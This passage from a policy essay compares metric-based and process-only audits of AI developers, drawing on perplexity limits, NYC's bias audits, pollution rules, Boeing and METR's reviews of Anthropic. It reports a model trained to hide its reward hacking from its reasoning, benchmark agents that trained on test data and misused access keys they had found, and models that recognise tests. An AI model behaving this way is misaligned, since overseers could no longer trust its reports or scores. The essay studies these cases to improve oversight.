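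Training can also hide bad behaviour from anyone who looks for it in a model's reasoning. Google reports in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a training run accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the checks but doesn't work. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61 percent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

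An auditor who measured honesty by counting how often the model admitted to hacks in its reasoning would have recorded a big improvement while the behaviour got worse. The run was small and did not produce a public model, but some evidence suggests that the penalty was the cause. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

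### Scores that share a name

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018. Only seven have become common reference points, 165 are in English only, and 137 have code repositories that the catalogue classes as stale. Developers have had more time to train on older questions, on purpose or by accident, though an old benchmark isn't necessarily a bad one.

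Benchmarks also use the same names for different measurements. In Solanke's catalogue, one "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another averages several aspects of safety for a particular user, and a third is a weighted score for medical advice. A 90 on one can't be compared with a 90 on another. A high "refusal rate" is good when the benchmark counts refusals of harmful requests and bad when it counts refusals of harmless ones.

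A model that refuses everything would score 100 percent on the biology test. The NESSiE benchmark addresses this by pairing its tasks. To succeed, a model must withhold information from someone who shouldn't have it and also provide information to someone who should. Models can do well on each task separately and still do badly on the pairs.

AI agents can game a metric too. PostTrainBench, another benchmark in the catalogue, gives agents limited computing power and asks them to improve the performance of other models. Some agents trained the models on the test data, some downloaded models that others had already tuned, and some misused access keys they had found. A developer that lets agents do much of its training may therefore have gamed a test without any employee deciding to. An auditor would need to examine how the developer produced the model as well as its score.

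### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a common metric for how advanced their models are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they reach set milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

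A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ))

A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

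Perplexity measures capability, not safety. Developers calculate it for the base model, before the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. A company could turn one base model into a chatbot that refuses 99.9 percent of biology requests and another that refuses none, and both would have the same base-model perplexity. Developers could use a perplexity limit to decide when to pause, but not to judge whether a particular product is safe.

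Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A limit on loss would push companies toward more of that training, and they could also game the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

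Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

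Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that, for a broad class of language models, low perplexity on a text doesn't guarantee that the model predicts it correctly. This is a reason for caution about using perplexity to choose between models.

The published figures also show why companies are hard to compare. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI measured 13 models on text from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The trend is informative, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement without the same text. This problem looks solvable, since Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity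 as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried about companies gaming the metric. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. The first such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, so the model would look very weak. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a concrete number is harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

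### New York City's bias ratio

New York City's requirement to measure AI products predates the 2026 laws. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

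Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the rates are 25 and 20 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.8. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. They repeat the calculation for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The city set no passing ratio, but employers often compare the results with the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination.

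The ratio is fairly reliable, since two auditors with the same records should get the same answer. It is less valid as a measure of fairness. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0, while one that accurately identified people with a required licence could score below 0.8 if a smaller share of applicants in one group had it. The result would differ under other fairness metrics, some of which can't all be satisfied at once. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that auditors who depend on their clients will choose metrics their clients can pass. New York took away much of that choice by prescribing one ratio.

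But employers still decided for themselves whether the law covered their tools. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer doesn't have to commission an audit if it concludes that its recruiters give more weight to their own judgment than to the tool's score.

Few employers published an audit report. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have no tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the scheme and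 found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When it checked 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A better ratio would not have fixed this, because a metric can't restrain auditors or inform applicants if employers decide for themselves whether to calculate it and officials rarely check.

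### Repairing a flawed metric

Supporters of metrics can reply that a test doesn't have to be perfect, as long as cheating on it is harder than meeting the standard. They can add that keeping the test secret, changing it or combining it with others makes cheating harder.

Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but if the auditor sends the questions to the developer's ordinary servers, the developer can record them. The auditor must then write new questions for every test or run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor. Secrecy also removes some of the openness that made the metric attractive, because outsiders can't judge whether the questions were fair. The auditor could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that others could check old verdicts without seeing the next test.

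After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told carmakers in September 2015 that it might test cars under conditions beyond the standard ones, and from 2017 the European Union required road tests with portable instruments for new types of car. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to examine what a model does in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't "think that you're looking". Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. That matters most for catastrophic risks, where even one real case may be too many. Changing a test also makes it harder to compare scores from year to year and gives more influence to whoever writes the new version.

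Combining tests helps if they have different weaknesses. For example, pairing a refusal test with a test of harmless requests catches a model that refuses everything. But if a model can recognise every test in a set, passing them all adds less assurance than it seems to. Requiring a pass on every test also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly fails a good model 10 percent of the time, that model has a 41 percent chance of failing at least one.

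An auditor can also inspect how the developer obtained the score. For a perplexity limit, Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps to train the model briefly themselves to reveal abilities the company has hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good technical reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could also make its perplexity look worse. An auditor would then have to decide whether the company had cheated, which brings back some of the discretion that the score was supposed to remove.

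## How much does a process-only audit leave to the auditor's judgment?

Almost every important finding in a process-only audit depends on the auditor's judgment, while a metric such as a perplexity score leaves some discretion, but less. The auditor must decide whether a threat model covers enough threats and whether a skipped step was serious, usually with no number to compare against. Supporters of process audits accept this discretion because auditors can learn things from procedures and records that they can't learn from tests.

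### What a process audit can reach

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way yet to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to game those tests.

Developers therefore rely on arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment here means a conflict between what a model pursues and what its developer intended. The company bases the claim partly on experience with earlier models and with training processes that it designed to be adversarial. An auditor can't write 2,000 test questions for a problem nobody has identified, but can check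 whether the company did this work and whether the results support the claim.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) also notes that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that leave no visible trace in the finished model. The paper compares AI with drugs and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole design process because they can't tell from the final product alone whether it is safe. It also argues that fixed standards go out of date quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and gained the ability to read and produce images, so a standard written for the launch version would soon have been useless. A rule requiring developers to assess each new ability before releasing it would still have applied.

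Process rules can fit companies that work differently. A filter on the developer's own servers may protect a model that customers can reach only through those servers, but it can't protect one whose weights anyone can download. An auditor can ask each company whether its controls suit the way it releases models, whereas a rule that required the filter would suit only companies that keep their models on their own servers.

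Finally, an auditor can examine decisions before any harm occurs. Manheim and colleagues suggest having developers predict a model's abilities before training and compare the predictions with test results. A model that does much better than its developer expected deserves closer examination, even if it passes every test.

This work also includes checking that controls are still running. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to block dangerous chemical and biological requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who regularly asked for proof that the classifier covered all the intended traffic might have found the gap sooner. A laboratory test of the model could easily have missed it.

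### Strict and lenient readings

A process-only audit depends on how the auditor reads the rules. California's disclosure law, SB 53, requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model. The test in the Illinois Act is whether a developer has "substantially complied", and Anthropic claims in its report that its threat modelling is "sufficient". An honest auditor could read each of these terms in at least two ways.

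| Wording | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Adequacy of mitigations" (SB 53) | Skilled attackers tried to get past the safeguards, and the remaining risk was below a level set in advance | A senior manager looked at the safeguards and recorded that they were adequate |
| "Reasonable" public statements about risk (SB 53 and Illinois) | A competent researcher who had seen all the company's test results would have said the same | The person who wrote the statement had some basis for it |
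| "Substantially complied" (Illinois) | The developer took every step that could have affected a release | The developer took most of the steps |
| "Material deviations" (Illinois) | Any departure from the framework that might have changed a decision | A departure that led to an incident |
| "Sufficient" threat modelling (Anthropic) | Outside experts looked for missing routes to a catastrophe and found none | The company covered the routes that researchers commonly discuss |

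Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments and the developer kept 38. It broke the other two by publishing a report two weeks late and by releasing a model before outside biologists had finished testing it. A lenient auditor could find substantial compliance, because the developer kept 95 percent of its commitments, and recommend better scheduling. A strict auditor could call the early release a material deviation, because the full test results might have led the developer to hold the model back. Both auditors would have the facts right and would have complied with the Act. A backcheck, meaning a repeat inspection by someone else, wouldn't settle which of them was right, because experts can disagree about what is material.

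Financial auditors must also decide what is "material", but they often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 percent of pre-tax profit. AI auditors have no comparable starting point. Legislators could supply one by listing deviations that always count as material, such as releasing a model before completing the promised tests.

Some discretion may be worth keeping, however. An experienced auditor may notice a hazard that no checklist mentions, much as environmental inspectors in India used their discretion to find the worst polluters. But a client can also look for an auditor who will use that discretion leniently.

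### When the paperwork is in order

Even an auditor with no wish to please the client may end up checking little more than paperwork. The accounting scholar Michael Power described how this happens in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), which studied the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities. Auditors couldn't inspect all the work of a large organisation directly, so they inspected the systems its managers used to check the work. Power called this the "control of control".

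In Power's account, an organisation can respond to auditing either by creating files and committees for the auditors that barely affect its daily work, or by reorganising that work around what auditors can check. In both cases, people may find the audit reassuring without learning from it whether patients or students are better off.

An AI developer could easily reassure a process-only auditor with paperwork. Suppose it keeps a risk register, minutes of a monthly safety committee and a signed form for every release. An auditor who samples 20 forms and finds 20 signatures has confirmed only that the forms were signed. The auditor would learn more by asking for an example of a release that the committee delayed or a test plan that someone rejected. If the company has no such example from the past three years, either its staff do unusually good work or the committee has little influence.

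The developer may also write an undemanding framework and receive a clean report for following it. One company might promise not to release any model that gives amateurs useful help with a biological weapon, while its rival promises that senior managers will "consider" the results of biology tests. Both promises cover the required subject, but the rival can satisfy its auditor with the minutes of one meeting.

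There is a similar case in privacy regulation. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* explains that these assessments measure a company against its own goals instead of an outside standard. It cites Chris Hoofnagle's finding that doing well in them had little to do with protecting privacy. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although it lost several court rulings in the same period, including some in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping laws.

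A developer can also revise its framework. Between its two risk reports of 2026, Anthropic updated its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, since companies learn more about the risks over time. But an auditor who checks only compliance has to apply the current version, whether it is stricter or looser than the last.

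Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a model that shows why a company might rationally stop at paperwork. A vendor of an AI system chooses how open to make it to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers will buy the system only if its openness reaches a fixed minimum. The vendor's expected penalty is

*λF* × *q* × (*p* + *Δ*)

where *λF* is the scale of the penalty, *q* is the chance of harm, *p* is the chance that the vendor's disclosures and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and *Δ* is the extra exposure from independent audits. More openness than the minimum costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor stops there. It spends on safety only as long as each extra dollar saves at least a dollar in expected penalties.

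In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing. With no independent audits and customers who find it very hard to switch, the vendor reduces it to 37 percent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent, and adding strong audit rights brings it to zero. With these invented numbers, the audit rights alone would also bring it to zero, even if customers were locked in.

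Audits have this effect in the model because they produce independent evidence that a regulator can use against the vendor. An auditor who only confirms that the paperwork meets the minimum would add nothing to *Δ*, and the vendor would have no new reason to make its product safer.

### What planning rules achieved for pollution

Other industries have used process rules for long enough that researchers can compare the paperwork with the results. The evidence on toxic chemicals is useful because large US factories must report their releases every year to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

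Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied laws in 14 states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Like the Massachusetts law, they generally did not require factories to reach a particular level of emissions. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at those under the laws with changes at the rest. The planning laws were associated with a fall of about 30 percent in releases relative to other plants, and plants under them were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect faded after about six years.

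King and Lenox (2000) examined Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*. The main US chemical trade association launched this programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the industry's reputation. Members pledged to follow codes of management practice for matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies, and adjusted emissions for each facility's size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

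The most obvious reason for the different results is that the state laws covered every plant that met their criteria, so a dirty plant couldn't opt out and a clean one gained no special recognition. Companies with poor records could join Responsible Care and share the reputation of better ones. Ignoring a state planning law was illegal, but in the years King and Lenox studied, Responsible Care had no explicit sanctions for members that neglected its codes, and members largely reported their own progress.

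The planning laws may also have worked because some reductions paid for themselves, as in Coglianese and Lazer's model. That would explain why the effect faded, since a plant can discover the easiest savings only once. An AI developer that studies its own hazards may also find some easy fixes, such as closing an account with more access than it needs, but it has less reason to volunteer for a fix that delays a profitable release by three months.

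Neither study is a randomised experiment. The states that passed planning laws may have differed from the others in ways Bennear couldn't fully account for, and both studies relied on factories' own reports. But both measured an outcome, in pounds of chemicals. If they had counted plans and signed codes instead, both programmes would have looked successful. AI developers have no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, though the incident reports that Illinois requires could become a small part of one.

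### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Legislators may not avoid these problems by replacing process rules with required results. For example, New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed local construction rules with a national code based on performance. The code required walls and roofs to provide "adequate resistance to penetration by, and the accumulation of, moisture from the outside". Builders could follow an approved design or persuade an inspector that another one would work as well.

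In the 1990s, New Zealand builders put up many houses with flat, stucco-like cladding and little or no roof overhang, often on frames of untreated timber. Water got behind the cladding and couldn't dry out, and the frames rotted. Inspectors from local councils and private certification firms had approved these houses. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost about NZ$11 billion.

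May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, blames a lack of accountability. The new system gave builders, suppliers and inspectors more freedom without making any of them clearly answerable for the results. The word "adequate" was part of the problem, because one inspector could ask for proof that water would drain from a wall while another could accept the manufacturer's brochure.

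The code was performance-based in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, but an inspection under it was not a metric-based audit, because the code set a goal without a measurement or threshold. The European AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate level" of accuracy lacks them too. New Zealand could have set a maximum moisture content for the timber, but a new frame would probably have passed, since the damage took years to appear. A better rule would have required builders to spray a sample wall with water for a fixed time and check that the inside stayed dry. An AI test also has to detect the problem before the public depends on the product.

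### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much skilled outsiders can find when they have wide discretion, and how hard it is for anyone else to check their conclusions. METR read the company's arguments about risk, compared them with the evidence and gave its opinion rather than a pass-or-fail verdict.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate.

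The evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in 1,000. Five people at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

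METR read the survey's questions, asked how Anthropic had followed up and got the company to agree to a correction. An auditor who checked only that the survey existed would have recorded the procedure as complete. Anthropic had the right to veto publication during METR's work, although it redacted nothing.

METR's grades still depended heavily on judgment. It called a flaw "significant" if it created real uncertainty without overturning the main conclusion, and "critical" if it was bad enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR graded no flaw as critical because it knew from its own tests and from months of public use that Opus 4.6 was not automating research. Without that knowledge, METR wrote, it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the same flaws critical. A reviewer who knew less could therefore have graded the same report more strictly.

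METR's access varied a good deal over the year. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. By then Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving another METR team access similar to an employee's.

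From 12 August to 29 October, that team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR saw training metrics, computing power and test scores for internal models, among other things, according to its own list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

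Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. One input to this estimate was a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Another evaluator could have reported a much smaller acceleration from the same data without making a mistake.

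METR also used the data to check the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

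In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Here, an evaluator with discretion was stricter than a simple numerical test, since 1.97 would have passed a check that the indicator was below 2.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. Anthropic also controlled part of the scope. Midway through the work, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic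 dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. But the redactions leave outsiders with little basis for judging the evaluator. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that if evaluators publish only a general verdict, nobody can tell a good investigation from a poor one, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. METR acknowledged that it is under pressure too, because it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

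## Do public agencies know enough to set metrics or supervise auditors?

The main argument for giving metrics to agencies that lack expertise is that an official who has never trained a model can see that 99.6 percent is more than 99, but probably can't judge whether METR was right to call the flaws in Anthropic's survey "significant" instead of "critical". An agency that can't follow the reasoning in a process-only audit can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, so lenient auditors have little to fear from it. If the law fixes a test and a threshold, the agency can pay a contractor to repeat the test and then compare two numbers.

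But someone has to choose the number first. For the biology test, that means knowing what an amateur attacker would ask, which answers would help, and whether 99 percent is strict enough. IFP, a think tank, has priced this kind of work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main centre for testing advanced AI. It estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would spend $24.6 million a year on developing tests and standards, almost twice the $13.7 million it would spend on running tests and monitoring the field.

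Running the tests takes skill too. IFP explains that evaluators must experiment to find the software set-up that brings out a model's full abilities. They must also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to learn whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was faulty. An official who looked only at the score would not know whether the set-up was inadequate or the result misleading.

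Metrics can reduce an agency's need for specialists if each test stays useful for long enough. The agency needs them mainly while it writes a test, which it can then use in many audits, whereas a supervisor of process-only audits needs expert judgment for every report. IFP assumes that many tests can run for years before they need major updates. That looks optimistic for a refusal test, because models already recognise tests well and developers can quickly train on familiar questions. An agency that has to rewrite the test every six months needs specialists permanently.

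### What outsiders can observe

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted government agencies into four types, based on whether outsiders can observe what an agency's staff do (its outputs) and whether they can observe what the work achieves (its outcomes). Each type has a rough counterpart among AI audits.

| Type | Work visible? | Results visible? | Example | Closest AI audit |
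|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | Metric-based audit with a valid test |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Process-only audit |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Search for flaws by the auditor's own methods, with findings others can reproduce |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrols | Expert review of a catastrophic risk, using confidential evidence |

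A metric-based audit counts as production work only if its test is valid. If it isn't, the agency can see only that the auditor ran the test, and the audit is as procedural as an inspection of files. When audits are meant to prevent rare catastrophes, nobody can observe their results in time. Ten years without an AI-assisted epidemic might mean that the audits worked, or that nobody had tried to cause one.

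Wilson thought that managers of procedural agencies tend to control how their staff work because they can't show what the work achieves. Staff also favour hazards they can see. In Wilson's account, the US workplace safety agency found accidents easier to deal with than slow damage to workers' health, since an inspector can spot an unguarded machine more easily than the cause of a cancer that appears 20 years later. An AI auditor may likewise report a missing signature but overlook a weak threat model.

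The categories fit audits only loosely, because Wilson devised them for agencies. Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, observes that Wilson often examined these categories more carefully than later scholars have. An agency can also require auditors to record their interviews and keep their test logs, which lets it check work it otherwise couldn't see.

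Managing by targets can make work worse when managers can measure only part of it. Honig (2022), in *Managing for Motivation as Public Performance Improvement Strategy in Education*, argues that targets require very good measurement. When managers can measure only one of several tasks, staff put their effort into that one and neglect the rest. Honig accepts that targets sometimes help. In one Indian programme, for example, time-stamped photographs of teachers raised attendance and led to modest gains in learning. But teachers in Delhi, working under many top-down rules, came to see their job as following directives, and the paperwork discouraged them.

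Where measurement is weak, Honig would give more freedom to staff who share the agency's mission. Private auditors who hope to keep a client may not share that mission, so the difficulty of measuring safety doesn't by itself justify trusting their judgment.

### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), shows how valuable officials' discretion can be. The state's environmental regulator normally chose which plants to inspect. The researchers randomly selected a treatment group from 960 industrial plants and doubled its inspection rate, but required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

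Plants in the treatment group complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the extra visits seldom reaching the worst polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, they found that inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. An estimate in a 2014 version of the paper supports this explanation. The average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because the regulator reserved its expensive penalties for extreme polluters.

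The threefold difference comes from a model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the small change in compliance. The regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

These results are a warning against replacing officials' choices with a fixed rota, but they don't undermine numerical standards. The plants already had legal emissions limits, and the inspectors' discretion was valuable because it let them choose which plants to inspect. An AI agency could likewise choose which models to test while enforcing a fixed threshold. Suppose it can test five of the 50 models that companies release in a year, and one of the 50 is dangerous. If it picks at random, it has a 10 percent chance of testing the dangerous one. If its staff know enough to narrow the search to ten models that include the dangerous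 one, and pick five of those, the chance is 50 percent.

It also matters who has the discretion. The state employed these inspectors, while the plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported false readings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An agency with numerical thresholds and many engineers can still miss a fatal flaw if it lets the manufacturer apply the thresholds. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

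The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to do this work.

Aviation rules set stricter frequency limits for more serious failures. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it, so the limit that applied depended on Boeing's judgment about pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's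 simulator tests had not reproduced the alarms that a failed sensor would set off along with MCAS.

Boeing then gave MCAS more power over the aircraft during development and didn't send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. According to the inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. Those engineers had little chance of correcting an assessment that described a weaker system.

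Delegation can be reasonable. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, during which flying became extremely safe, and it could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part itself. But an agency that delegates may stop doing the hardest work and gradually lose the people who could recognise a bad answer. A December 2020 law partly addresses this risk by requiring the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on critical systems. An AI agency with a 99 percent threshold would need a similar rule, because a developer allowed to decide which requests count as dangerous has a lot of influence over its own score.

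### How many officials would it take?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They cover company accounts, credit ratings, aircraft, medical software, radio devices, large online platforms and cybersecurity in three settings. For each regime, the paper examines who writes the audit rules, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies did more of this work where a few firms dominated the market and where audits were "critical", meaning that outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, firms' claims were costly to verify or the information was sensitive.

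Stein and colleagues use these cases to propose how to divide AI auditing between public and private bodies. Public bodies or auditors they appoint would test models for critical risks, especially where the tests require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could inspect governance and most security, and run standard tests that don't require such access, under public supervision. The state would then need technical specialists most for its own model testing, which is the work closest to a metric-based audit. An agency that only supervises private auditors can rely more on generalists.

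The comparison describes how regimes work but doesn't measure whether they prevent harm. Its scores also rest on rough proxies, such as Google News results for public concern. AI's average score ranged from 1.7 to 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.5 for credit ratings and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. People who disagree about the danger of AI could therefore use the same framework to recommend very different agencies.

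The researchers estimated staff numbers by counting the public employees involved in audits in each industry and scaling by revenue to the American AI industry, which had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024. In aviation, the FAA has about 1,800 such staff for $63 billion of revenue, or 29 per billion dollars, which scales to about 720 for AI.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI | Technical share |
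|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

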